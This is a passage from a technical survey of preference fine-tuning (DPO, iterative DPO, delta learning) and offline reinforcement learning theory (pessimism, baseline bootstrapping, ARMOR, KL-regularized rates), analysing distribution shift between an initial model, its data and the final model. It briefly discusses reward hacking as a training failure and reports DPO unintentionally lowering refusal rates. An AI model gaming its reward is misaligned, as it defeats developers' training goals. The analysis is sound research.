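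A response's probability under the initial model also depends on its length. *P2-DPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts a response as on-policy if this probability exceeds a small constant. But if a model gives each token of a 200-token response a probability of 0.8, the whole response has a probability of about $4 \times 10^{-20}$. A fixed threshold would therefore exclude most long responses that the model writes. Averaging the log-likelihood per token avoids this.

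A more serious limitation is that the measure detects responses that are common in the data but rare from the initial model, and largely misses the reverse. In the earlier example with four responses, the average negative log-likelihood is 2.03 for the data and 1.22 for the initial model's own samples. Most of the 2.03 comes from response D, which makes up half of the data but only 5% of the model's answers. Response C contributes only 0.01, although it makes up a quarter of the model's answers and 1% of the data. If the dataset replaced C with A, the measure would improve slightly, from 2.030 to 2.025, while the coverage ratio for C would go from 25 to infinity.

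So the likelihood of the data under the initial model can help developers find responses in the data that the model rarely gives, but not good answers that the model gives and the data lack. Those missing answers are the ones at risk in Type II reward hacking. Finding them would require the probability of the model's responses under the data distribution, which developers often can't compute.

### What the gap does to the gradient

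For one pair, a DPO step moves the parameters in the direction

$$\beta\, w\,\big[\nabla \log \pi(y^+ \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y^- \mid x)\big], \qquad w = \sigma\big(\hat r(x, y^-) - \hat r(x, y^+)\big)$$

where $\hat r$ is the implicit reward. At the start, every implicit reward is zero and $w$ is ½ for every pair, whichever model wrote it. *P2-DPO* contains an argument to the contrary. It holds that a chosen response with almost no probability under the initial model has an almost infinite implicit reward, so that $w$ vanishes and the pair teaches nothing. This overlooks that the response is just as improbable under the model in training, so the ratio of the two probabilities is 1.

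A weaker version of the argument does hold, namely that DPO can fit improbable pairs without improving what the model writes. Suppose the chosen response starts with a probability of $10^{-20}$ and training makes it 100,000 times as likely, while the rejected response becomes 100,000 times less likely. With $\beta = 0.1$, $w$ falls from 0.5 to 0.09, and the pair then has little further effect. Yet the model still almost never gives the chosen response, and its usual answers to the prompt may not have changed.

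Such pairs can also change the usual answers in ways that nobody intended. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, describe a *squeezing effect*, in which pushing down an unlikely response concentrates probability on the likeliest one. It follows from the softmax, the function that turns a model's raw scores for the possible tokens into probabilities. A gradient step of size $\eta$ that lowers the log-probability of token $y^-$ changes the raw scores $z$ by

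$$\Delta z_{y^-} = -\eta\,(1 - \pi_{y^-}), \qquad \Delta z_i = \eta\, \pi_i \;\text{ for every other token } i$$

The score of every other token rises in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely of them rises the most. The table gives an invented example with $\eta = 1$, in percent.

| Token | Start | Push D down once | Push D down five times | Push B down once |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
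| A | 60 | 68.3 | 97.1 | 80.9 |
| B | 30 | 25.3 | 2.6 | 11.0 |
| C | 9 | 6.2 | 0.4 | 7.3 |
| D | 1 | 0.2 | <0.1 | 0.7 |

When the step pushes B down, A gains 20.9 points, 19 of them from B. When it pushes D down, A gains 8.3 points, but D had only 1 point to lose, so almost all of the gain comes from B and C. In this second case, no comparison involved B or C, and either might be the best answer, but after five steps they have almost no probability left. Off-policy data are more likely to have this effect because their rejected responses tend to be improbable under the initial model.

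DPO also pushes the chosen response up, which offsets part of this. Where the two responses share their preceding text, raising one token and lowering another changes only those two tokens' scores, because the $\eta\,\pi_i$ terms cancel. Once the responses diverge, their later tokens follow different text and the terms no longer cancel. Ren and Sutherland prove the squeezing effect for a single softmax and say that the combined effect in a language model is more complicated.

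Ren and Sutherland's experiments fit the account. They trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 pairs from UltraFeedback or from Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. During DPO they tracked the log-probability of the chosen and rejected responses, paraphrases of both, and unrelated sentences. All of these became less likely. They also tracked the most likely token at each position, given the chosen response up to that point. The total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 within eight passes through the data. The most likely tokens don't necessarily form a good answer, and they suggest that this concentration of probability could explain why some models start to repeat phrases after preference fine-tuning.

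Their remedy is to fine-tune the initial model on the rejected responses as well as the chosen ones before running DPO. This teaches the model answers that DPO will then train it to avoid, and before DPO the resulting model was slightly worse than one prepared in the usual way, winning 47% of comparisons between them. After four passes of DPO on both models, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude. This is some of the most direct evidence that the initial-data shift does harm, since both models trained on the same preference pairs but differed in how likely those pairs were at the start. However, the extra fine-tuning also exposed one model to twice as many responses, and four to eight passes of DPO is a lot when many recipes use one.

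### Likelihood displacement

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) studies a closely related phenomenon called *likelihood displacement*, in which the chosen responses become less likely on average even though the DPO loss falls. The loss can still fall if the likelihood of the rejected responses drops further. Razin and colleagues call the displacement benign if the probability goes to equally good responses, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

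In experiments with a single prompt and one-token answers, preference fine-tuning lowered the probability of the preferred answer. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, but much of the lost probability went to variants such as "yes". Training Gemma-2B to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.65 to 0.44 and raised that of "yes" and "Yeah", which mean the opposite of the preferred answer.

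The cause in this case is how a language model scores tokens. A token's score is the inner product of a vector $h$, which represents the text so far, and the token's vector $W$. DPO moves $h$ in the direction $W_{y^+} - W_{y^-}$. When the chosen and rejected tokens have similar meanings, the subtraction removes most of what their vectors share. The remaining direction may have little to do with the chosen token, and any other token whose vector points that way gains probability. The squeezing effect can't explain this case, since both answers follow the same text and the softmax terms cancel.

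For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from the sums of the $h$ vectors along each response:

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \Big\langle \sum_k h^+_k,\; \sum_k h^-_k \Big\rangle - \Big\| \sum_k h^+_k \Big\|^2$$

A high score means the model represents the two responses similarly. The researchers ranked UltraFeedback pairs by this score and trained on subsets of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. Training on higher-scoring subsets lowered the probability of the chosen responses more, while training on the lowest-scoring subsets raised it. Edit distance, a count of the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict the effect.

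Razin and colleagues took two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests and used DPO to try to make them refuse more often. They sampled two responses to each unsafe prompt, had a judge model identify the refusals, and labeled refusals as preferred over answers. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so a separate reward model chose between them. DPO instead lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts, from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The rates fell by similar amounts on test prompts.

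This damage should not be attributed to the initial-data shift, because the models had written both responses in every pair, so at the start there was essentially no shift beyond what the selection of labels introduced. When Razin and colleagues trained on human-labelled pairs from a diverse set of other models, the chosen responses became more likely and the refusal rate did not fall. Off-policy data were safer here, presumably because their pairs contrasted more clearly. Keeping only the 5% of the models' own pairs whose two responses were least similar, after adjusting for length, raised the refusal rate.

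*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats the squeezing effect and likelihood displacement as the same phenomenon. It attributes both to training steps that lower the probability of rejected responses, which amplify errors along directions where the loss curves steeply, and proposes an optimizer that avoids steep regions. The optimizer may well help in both cases, but the distinction still matters when deciding where preference data should come from. Squeezing is worst when the rejected response is unlikely, so sampling from the initial model reduces it. However, sampling both responses from the same model can produce more pairs that resemble each other, and displacement through similarity is worst for those pairs.

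### When the rejected response starts out more likely

A different mismatch concerns the order of the two responses. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, define a margin for the model in training and another for the initial model:

$$\Delta = \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi(y^- \mid x)}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{ref}} = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}$$

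The weight in the DPO gradient is $\sigma(-\beta(\Delta - \Delta_{\text{ref}}))$, so it shrinks as soon as the model improves on its starting point. In an example from Yuan and colleagues with $\beta = 1$, $\Delta_{\text{ref}} = -3$ and $\Delta = -1$, the rejected response is still 2.7 times as likely as the chosen one, but the weight has dropped to 0.12. They call this *premature satisfaction*. With $\beta = 0.1$, the same weight requires margins ten times as large, which long responses can reach because their log-probabilities add up over many tokens.

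Yuan and colleagues computed $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ on UltraFeedback for several versions of Llama-3-8B. Even for a version already fine-tuned on preferences with SimPO, the rejected response was more likely than the chosen one in about 45% of pairs. Their method, HyPO, replaces $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ with zero whenever it is negative, so that the gradient stays strong until the chosen response is at least as likely as the rejected one. The full method, which also uses a better reference model and an extra margin, beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2 by an average of 8.9 points with Llama-3 models. Without those two additions, the gain was 4.7 points.

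This is good evidence that the reference term can slow learning, but weak evidence about the initial-data shift. The margin measures how likely one response is relative to the other, so it can be the same whether both are likely or both are unlikely. If a model wrote both responses and the labels were unrelated to likelihood, the rejected response would be more likely in half of the pairs, so 45% is unremarkable. It is also debatable whether the satisfaction is premature. At the optimum of the penalized objective, the margin equals $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ plus the reward difference divided by $\beta$. This can be negative, in which case DPO stops where the KL penalty requires it to. HyPO in effect drops the penalty for pairs where the rejected response is more likely under the initial model. Yuan and colleagues concede that this can amplify errors when the label is wrong.

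### What fresh responses add

If the initial-data shift does harm, collecting responses from the model in training should help. The usual method is *iterative DPO*. Developers first fit a separate preference model, much like a reward model, to the existing comparisons. The current language model then generates several responses to each prompt in a batch, the preference model selects the best and the worst, and DPO trains on those pairs. The next round starts from the updated model and new prompts. Because each round begins with the current model's own responses, the gap between the model and the data has less time to grow.

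Most early comparisons favored this approach. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) discusses two studies from 2024. Tajwar and colleagues examined when on-policy sampling and contrastive losses (those that push some responses down) improve results. Tang and colleagues tested whether the data, the loss function, the optimization process or scale explained the advantage of fresh data. An important difference between the studies is where the labels came from. In Tajwar and colleagues' setting, the preference model had learned from much more data than ordinary DPO received, so an advantage was to be expected. Tang and colleagues gave both methods the same comparisons. A preference model can't contain more information about human preferences than the comparisons used to train it, so an advantage in that setting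 is harder to explain.

Zhang and colleagues thought a separate preference model with a single output score might learn preferences more accurately than DPO's implicit reward, even from the same data. To test this, they had a gold reward model label Anthropic's dialogue dataset and then trained Pythia models of 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. The separate preference model matched the gold model's preference probabilities more closely than the implicit reward did, and was better at picking the best and worst of 2 to 16 new responses. When they flipped labels at random, the implicit reward could memorize the noisy labels but the separate model could not, which suggests that DPO fits noise more easily.

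They then built a method that uses the better labels without the fresh responses. It runs DPO on the original pairs but replaces each all-or-nothing label with a blend of that label and the preference model's probability. The table gives win rates for the 2.8-billion-parameter model, averaged over comparisons with the initial model's responses and with the dataset's chosen responses.

| Method | Responses | Correct labels | 30% of labels flipped | 45% flipped | Hours |
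| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | Dataset | 63.3 | 49.1 | 37.6 | 0.92 |
| DPO with distilled labels | Dataset | 68.0 | 59.6 | 39.9 | 1.55 |
| Iterative DPO, three rounds | Model in training | 72.7 | 54.4 | 11.3 | 2.67 |

With correct labels, the distilled method was 4.7 points ahead of ordinary DPO and 4.7 points behind iterative DPO, though Zhang and colleagues describe it as comparable to iterative DPO. It therefore gained about half of iterative DPO's advantage without changing any responses, and so without changing the initial-data shift. The other half may come from fresh responses, but iterative DPO also differs in training only on the best and worst of several candidates.

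Fresh responses alone were not enough. After one round on a third of the prompts, iterative DPO had a win rate of only 41.2%. With 45% of labels flipped, it ended with a lower true reward than the initial model. At that noise level the preference model was close to useless, and each round trained the language model on more of the preference model's errors.

Even with good labels, iterative DPO moves part of the problem to the preference model, which was trained on the old responses and has to extrapolate to the new ones. Unless people label some of the new responses, the shift between the final model and the data reappears in the preference model. The importance weighting of Ackermann and colleagues is one attempt to correct it.

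A reward model might also work worse for a policy from another model family. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, includes relevant PPO experiments, but it groups off-policy reward models with those trained on prompts from a different distribution. These models scored well on the benchmark and were good at selecting the best of several samples, but they lagged in PPO. The shortfall could come from the prompts, the model family or both. The result does show that a high benchmark score does not guarantee good results in PPO.

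### Off-policy pairs that work

Some of the best results in open post-training come from responses that the initial model did not write. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, argue that the quality of each response matters less than the difference between them. They removed from UltraFeedback all responses by models close to or better than Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct in ability, and trained two stronger Llama models on what remained. Training the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate the chosen responses lowered its average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1. DPO on the same responses, paired with even weaker ones, raised the average from 63.9 to 64.5.

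In a toy experiment, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct initially wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. Fine-tuning on answers with three headings reduced the average to 4.4. DPO on pairs in which the preferred response had three headings and the other had two raised it to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. The average fell to 1.1 when the preference was reversed and hardly changed when both responses had three headings. The model learned the direction of the difference between the responses and went far beyond either one. Weak data can therefore improve a strong model, but a small stylistic difference can also lead to an enormous final-data shift.

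Geng and colleagues explain the direction with a simple classifier. The input $x$ is a random Gaussian vector, the true label is 1 when $\langle \theta^*, x \rangle \ge 0$, and the student is a logistic regression. A better teacher $\theta_c$ supplies the chosen labels and a worse one $\theta_r$ the rejected labels. If the loss is just the difference in log-probability, the expected update is proportional to

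$$\frac{\theta_c}{\|\theta_c\|} - \frac{\theta_r}{\|\theta_r\|}$$

Its inner product with the unit vector $\theta^*$ is $\alpha_c - \alpha_r$, the difference between the teachers' cosine similarities to the truth. This difference is positive whenever the chosen teacher is better, even if both are bad. The student doesn't appear in the formula, so its distance from the teachers doesn't affect the direction of the update.

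How much the student gains depends on its own similarity to the truth, $\alpha_0$, because the useful part of the signal is proportional to $(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2)$. For teachers with $\alpha_c = 0.5$ and $\alpha_r = 0.3$, this is 0.15 when $\alpha_0 = 0.5$ but only 0.038 when $\alpha_0 = 0.9$. The teachers' errors also enter the update. In high dimensions they rarely line up with the student's errors, but they accumulate, so the proof guarantees an improvement only for a limited amount of training. The proof is also for a linear classifier trained on fresh examples, which is very different from a language model trained on a fixed set of long responses.

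The idea worked well at full scale. Geng and colleagues started from the supervised version of Tülu 3, an open 8-billion-parameter model. The official Tülu 3 preference data use responses from strong models and about $10,000 worth of GPT-4o labels. Geng and colleagues replaced this data with pairs that always had a response from Qwen 2.5 3B as chosen and one from Qwen 2.5 1.5B as rejected. The average over 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4, against 63.0 with the official data. The score still rose by 2.1 points when the chosen responses came from a 1.5B model whose own average was 11.4 points below that of the model being trained.

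The Qwen3 pairs in *Olmo 3* apply the same principle with a much larger difference between the two models. The developers also used these pairs because few open models produced visible reasoning at the time, which made it hard to assemble a varied pool of responses for a judge to rank. DPO raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model's score from 66.2 to 70.7 on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition and from 75.8 to 81.9 on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, but its instruction-following scores slipped.

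A decline after training on reused preference data is weak evidence of distribution shift until more ordinary causes are ruled out. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose developers reused Olmo 3's preference data. The model is a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks. At first, DPO made it less accurate, but the same recipe caused no such loss in an ordinary dense model. The developers suspected the mechanisms that spread tokens evenly over the subnetworks, because their settings suited the much higher learning rates of earlier stages. With those mechanisms switched off, DPO improved the model.

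### What the conflicting results have in common

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the experiments compared different things. Geng and colleagues showed that cheap off-policy pairs can match expensive ones drawn from strong models, but they did not compare their pairs with an iterative method in which the 8-billion-parameter model wrote both responses and a good judge ranked them. Off-policy pairs can therefore work well even if fresh pairs from the model being trained work better.

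The difference between the two responses in each pair explains more than their distance from the initial model. DPO amplifies whatever separates chosen from rejected responses. Two Qwen models of different sizes write in similar ways, so quality makes up much of the difference between their responses. In the refusal experiment, most pairs consisted of two refusals, which left DPO little useful difference to amplify. In most of Yamamoto and Kawahara's pairs, the main difference was style, because about two thirds of the model's own answers agreed with the reference answer on the facts. Ordinary DPO taught the model the style and did not improve accuracy. Yamamoto and Kawahara then reversed the preference in the pairs that differed only in style, with a weight chosen so that the pressure on style cancelled out at the start of training. Accuracy improved, although the reference answers were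 as far from the initial model as before.

Some findings don't fit this explanation. Geng and colleagues tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models. Results improved with the difference in judged quality up to about half a point on a five-point scale, then leveled off. Only two pairings made the student worse, and both used chosen responses from the 72B model, with rejected responses from either the 32B or the 14B model. In both cases, the chosen and rejected responses became less likely during training. Geng and colleagues suggest that both responses were much better than the student's own, so DPO made good behavior less likely. But that should also apply to pairing chosen responses from 32B with rejected ones from 14B, which did no harm. They leave open which properties of the difference matter besides its size.

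It is also unclear why the squeezing effect doesn't spoil the Olmo 3 recipe. Rejected responses from a 0.6B model should be improbable under a capable 32B one, and Ren and Sutherland expect the most damage when rejected responses are improbable. Perhaps the training was too short for the damage to build up, or the weak model's responses were less improbable than they seem. Geng and colleagues compared their datasets by judged quality, which doesn't show how likely the student was to write the responses. An experiment could separate the effects of quality and likelihood by varying the likelihood of the pairs under the initial model while keeping their quality and labels fixed. Ren and Sutherland's extra fine-tuning on rejected responses comes closest to this, but they tried it only on small models.

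## How conventional offline reinforcement learning differs

Pessimism is offline reinforcement learning's well-developed remedy for the final-data shift. However, the standard theory leaves out the initial model, and a pessimistic method can discard good behavior that the data barely cover. Rashidinejad and Tian write that offline reinforcement learning "typically" considers a single distribution shift. The word "typically" is needed because, by 2022, a few researchers had already studied starting policies that the data don't cover.

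### The standard problem

Most reinforcement learning works by trial and error, which is a poor way to choose treatments for patients. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) mentions clinical trials, recommendation systems and online education as areas where experiments affect real people and accurate simulators are hard to build. Offline reinforcement learning uses records of past decisions instead. Each record contains the state (the situation at the time), the action, the reward and the next state. The actions came from a behavior policy, such as the usual practice of a hospital's doctors. The learner can't collect more data, so it can't observe what an unrecorded action would have done.

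In conventional offline reinforcement learning, the goal is a policy with the highest expected reward. The learner doesn't have to start from any particular policy, so the only distribution shift is between the policy it learns and the data.

Older theory assumed that the data covered every policy the learner might choose. Jiang and Xie describe a tree-shaped environment where this is infeasible. There are $A$ actions at each of $H$ steps, and every sequence of actions leads to a different final state. The tree has $A^H$ paths, so however the data were chosen, at least one path has a probability of $A^{-H}$ or less in the data. Text generation has the same tree structure, because two different openings never become the same text later on.

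### Single-policy concentrability

Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, require the data to cover only one policy, the optimal one. For a problem with a single step, their measure of coverage is

$$C^* = \max_{x, y} \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy and $\mu$ is the behavior policy. This is *single-policy concentrability*. With several steps, the ratio compares how often the optimal policy and the data reach a given state and take a given action there. Bad actions can be missing from the data without making $C^*$ any larger. Its lowest value is 1, which it takes when the behavior policy is itself optimal.

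Suppose a dataset has 1,000 records of two actions, 990 of A and 10 of B. Each action earns a reward of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. If A is the better action, the optimal policy always chooses it and $C^* = 1/0.99 \approx 1.01$. If B is better, $C^* = 1/0.01 = 100$. The dataset has the same mix of actions in both cases, but it is far more useful when A is better.

For problems with one state, Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that a pessimistic algorithm falls short of the best action by about $\sqrt{C^*/N}$ after $N$ records, ignoring logarithmic factors. The best action has about $N/C^*$ records, and the error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of records it uses. In the example, the shortfall is about 0.03 if A is better and 0.32 if B is. When $C^*$ is below 2, choosing the most common action and ignoring the rewards works even better. The best action then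 makes up more than half of the data, so this choice is almost certain to be right once the dataset is large.

With $S$ separate states, the shortfall becomes roughly $\sqrt{S(C^*-1)/N} + S/N$. If each prompt counts as a state, UltraFeedback has four responses per state, so even with perfect demonstrations the shortfall would be about $S/N = 0.25$, a quarter of the reward range. The formula doesn't account for a language model's ability to generalize between prompts. Such rates therefore help explain how coverage matters, but they are a poor guide to how much data a language model needs.

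### Pessimism and its guarantee

Suppose A succeeds 60% of the time and B 50%. A simple method chooses the action with the higher average reward in the data. Since B has only ten records, its average is higher than A's in about 27% of datasets, and the method then wrongly chooses B. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) calls this problem *spurious correlation*. The estimation errors average to zero for any fixed action, but not for one the learner chose because its estimate was high.

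A pessimistic algorithm subtracts a margin for uncertainty from each average before comparing them. In the example, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, gives margins of 0.05 for A and 0.47 for B. With at least 95% probability, both averages are within these margins of their true values. The lower bound for A is then about 0.55. The lower bound for B would be about 0.53 even if all ten attempts had succeeded, so the algorithm chooses A.

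The general guarantee has a short proof. Let $R(a)$ be the true reward of action $a$, let $R^-(a)$ be its lower bound, and let $\hat a$ be the action with the highest lower bound. For any other action $a^\dagger$,

$$R(\hat a) \;\ge\; R^-(\hat a) \;\ge\; R^-(a^\dagger)$$

so the chosen action falls short of $a^\dagger$ by at most $R(a^\dagger) - R^-(a^\dagger)$, which is at most twice the margin for $a^\dagger$. The uncertainty about all the other actions has dropped out. As Jiang and Xie point out, $a^\dagger$ doesn't have to be the optimal action. If the data say little about the optimal action, the algorithm still does nearly as well as the best action that they cover well.

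Jin and colleagues extend the argument to several steps, where the shortfall is at most twice the total uncertainty along the optimal policy's path. They also prove that when rewards and transitions are linear in known features, no method using only the dataset can do much better in the worst case.

### A good initial model that the data barely cover

Suppose B succeeds 90% of the time and a developer has an initial model that chooses B in 90% of cases. The model's expected reward is 0.87. The pessimistic algorithm still chooses A, because the lower bound for B cannot exceed 0.53 whatever the ten records show, so the expected reward drops to 0.60.

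This doesn't violate the guarantee. The chosen action's reward is within about 0.1 of A's, as guaranteed, but the guarantee allows it to fall short of B's by up to 0.94, almost the entire reward range. The optimality result of Jin and colleagues doesn't help either, because it compares methods that use only the dataset, which lacks the information the initial model gained from pretraining and demonstrations.

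Rashidinejad and Tian likewise say that the guarantees of pessimistic offline reinforcement learning do not cover their example of Type II reward hacking. The two-action example suggests a stronger conclusion, that pessimism, a remedy for Type I, can do the same damage as Type II. Pessimism lowers the estimate for a poorly covered good response in every dataset, whereas Rashidinejad and Tian's example depends on an unlucky label.

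### Comparisons, whole responses and the penalty

Preference fine-tuning also differs in its feedback. An ordinary reward is informative on its own, but a comparison gives information only about the difference between two rewards. If a dataset compares response A only with B, and C only with D, even a million labels would not show whether A is better than C, unless the learner can infer it from similarities between the responses. How well the data cover a response therefore depends on which responses it was compared with, as well as how often it appears.

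Treating a whole response as one action leaves no later states to consider, which removes a difficulty that much of the offline literature addresses. In a problem with several steps, the value of an action depends on the states that follow it, so errors about later states affect the estimates for earlier ones.

Many offline reinforcement learning methods penalize distance from the behavior policy, which is a form of pessimism because it keeps the learner near the data. The KL penalty in fine-tuning instead penalizes distance from the initial model, so it keeps the learner near the data only if that model generated the data. The guarantee for the chi-squared penalty of Huang and colleagues depends on the same condition.

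### Copying the baseline where data are scarce

One branch of offline reinforcement learning, *safe policy improvement*, has always started from an existing policy and aimed to train a new one that is at least as good. In *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019), the new policy must keep the existing policy's probability for any state-action pair that occurs fewer than $N_\wedge$ times in the data. In each state, the remaining probability goes to the action with the highest estimated value among those that meet this threshold.

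With a threshold of 50 records in the two-action example, the method keeps B's probability at 90%. The other 10% can only go to A, so the policy doesn't change and its reward is still 0.87. If there were a third action with many records, the method could move probability between it and A.

Laroche and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the new policy is at least nearly as good as the baseline. In tests on 100,000 random datasets per setting, their method outperformed existing algorithms both on average and in the worst 1% of runs. The theory is very conservative, though. For a grid of 25 cells with four actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and returns of at most 1, their formula for limiting the loss to 0.1 with 95% confidence gives a threshold of about 8 million records per state and action, but in practice they tune it.

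The proof assumes that the baseline collected the data, which would rule out an initial-data shift. For a single-step problem, this assumption seems unnecessary. The new policy $\pi$ and the baseline $\pi_0$ give the same probability to every poorly covered action, so those actions cancel when we compare their expected rewards:

$$J(\pi) - J(\pi_0) = \sum_{a \text{ well covered}} \big(\pi(a) - \pi_0(a)\big)\, R(a)$$

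Here $J$ is the expected reward. The difference depends only on actions with many records, regardless of the records' source. The argument is harder to make with several steps, because rarely recorded actions can lead to states where the baseline's performance is unknown.

Counting is the larger obstacle for language models. Nearly every long response has a count of zero, so the rule would reproduce the initial model exactly. Laroche and colleagues faced a similar problem with neural networks and used "pseudo-counts", which count the records of similar states towards a state's total. A version for text would need a reliable way to tell when two responses are similar enough that evidence about the quality of one applies to the other.

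In *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020) dropped the requirement that the baseline be known. They estimated it from how often each action occurs in the data, and showed that this adds an error that shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of recorded episodes. But the baseline is still the policy that collected the data. By contrast, developers who fine-tune on reused preference data know the initial model but often don't know the source of the data.

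### Pessimism relative to a reference policy

ARMOR, short for Adversarial Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning, drops the assumption that the baseline policy collected the data. *ARMOR* (Xie, Bhardwaj et al., 2022) introduced the method, and *Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Bhardwaj, Xie et al., 2023) added a practical implementation. Both papers note that the data often come from a different policy than the one people want to improve. In robotics, for example, the available recordings may come from a different task.

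The method first collects all the candidate environments that fit the data nearly as well as the best-fitting one. Call this set $\mathcal{M}_\alpha$, where $\alpha$ controls how much worse the fit may be. It then chooses the policy whose advantage over the reference policy is largest in the least favorable of these environments:

$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \min_{M \in \mathcal{M}_\alpha} \big[\, J_M(\pi) - J_M(\pi_{\text{ref}})\, \big]$$

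Ordinary pessimism would maximize the worst case of $J_M(\pi)$ alone. Subtracting $J_M(\pi_{\text{ref}})$ makes it possible to prove that the chosen policy is never worse than the reference policy. The reference policy is one of the candidates, and its advantage over itself is zero in every environment, so the chosen policy has a worst-case advantage of at least zero. If the true environment is in the set, the true advantage is at least that large, regardless of coverage.

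Bhardwaj and colleagues illustrate this with a row of five cells. The agent starts in the middle and receives a reward of 0.1 at the left end or 1.0 at the right end. The data come from a policy that always goes left, while the reference policy always goes right. Typical offline methods learn to go left because that is the best behavior in the data. ARMOR has to account for environments in which going right gives a high reward, and there it can do as well as the reference policy only by going right too.

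The proof requires two assumptions besides a large enough $\alpha$. The first is that the reference policy is among the policies the method can choose, which always holds in fine-tuning because the initial model is the starting setting of the parameters. The second is that the true environment is among the candidates. In fine-tuning, the counterpart is that some reward model in the class matches the true reward, which can fail under misspecification.

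The objective suits preference data in one respect, because comparisons leave the overall level of the reward for each prompt undetermined and that level cancels in $J(\pi) - J(\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The search for the least favorable environment is harder to carry over. Even for ordinary control tasks, Bhardwaj and colleagues implement a relaxed version of the objective with neural networks, so the exact guarantee does not apply to their experiments.

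Protection against getting worse is also different from a guarantee of improvement. ARMOR can compete with the best covered policy when $\alpha$ is well chosen, but the bound on its shortfall is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\mathfrak{C}(\pi^\dagger)} + \sqrt{\mathfrak{C}(\pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

where $\pi^\dagger$ is the policy it competes with and $\mathfrak{C}$ is a version of concentrability that allows for generalization. If the data cover the reference policy badly, the second term is large and the bound may promise no improvement at all.

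In the two-action example, ARMOR improves on a policy only if the confidence intervals for A and B don't overlap. With averages of 0.60 and 0.90, the intervals run from 0.55 to 0.65 for A and from 0.43 to 1 for B, so they overlap. Moving probability toward either action could make the policy worse in some environment that fits the data, so ARMOR leaves the initial model unchanged. Xie and colleagues prove more generally that ARMOR can't improve on any policy that is optimal in at least one candidate environment, even an implausibly optimistic one.

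The table compares the methods on 1,000 records, averaged over possible datasets. The success rate of A is 60% throughout.

| Method | Reward if B succeeds 50% of the time | Reward if B succeeds 90% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Initial model (chooses B 90% of the time) | 0.51 | 0.87 |
| Highest average in the data | 0.57 | 0.90 |
| Pessimism | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Baseline bootstrapping or ARMOR | 0.51 | 0.87 |

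Pessimism does best when the initial model has a bad tendency and worst when it has a good one. Methods that protect the initial model preserve the tendency in either case, because ten records are too few to show whether it is good or bad. Xie and colleagues conclude that the choice of reference policy defines the learner's objective and can't be treated as a mere setting. Choosing the action with the highest average does well here, but only because just one rare action could have a misleading average.

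ARMOR deals with a reference policy outside the data. The reference policy corresponds to the initial model, so this is the shift between the initial model and the data. The standard offline reinforcement learning problem involves only one shift, but not all work in the field is limited to that one.

### Learning with a KL penalty

In 2026, several theorists worked out how much data offline learning needs when the objective includes a KL penalty. This brings the initial model into the standard problem, because the policy to compete with is now the regularized optimum, the exact solution of the penalized objective for the true reward. Success means coming within $\varepsilon$ of its penalized reward. Such a result also protects the initial model. The initial model pays no penalty, so its penalized reward equals its expected reward, and the optimum's is at least as high. Removing the penalty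 from the final model's score can only raise it. Hence

$$J(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; J(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \varepsilon$$

With enough data, the final model is at most slightly worse than the initial one. The amount of data needed depends on $C$, the largest ratio between the regularized optimum and the data distribution.

If the initial model generated the data, coverage is automatic. With one step and rewards between 0 and 1, the ratio can't exceed $e^{1/\beta}$, but it can still be very large. Suppose that $\beta = 0.1$ and that one response in a million has a reward of 1, while all others have a reward of 0. The regularized optimum produces the good response about 2% of the time, roughly 21,500 times as often as the initial model does. A dataset of 100,000 responses from the initial model would probably not contain it.

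If the data came from a source other than the initial model, it may not cover all the necessary actions. Hao, Jiang and Qiu (2026) point out in *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* that the data must include every action the reference policy can take in the states the optimal policy visits. The best policy can ignore most actions without a penalty, but a KL penalty makes it give some probability to everything the reference policy might do, which for a language model means every possible response. In the earlier example with four responses, the final model's concentrability is 45. It would be 1.8 if the initial model had generated the data, and infinite if the data left out response C.

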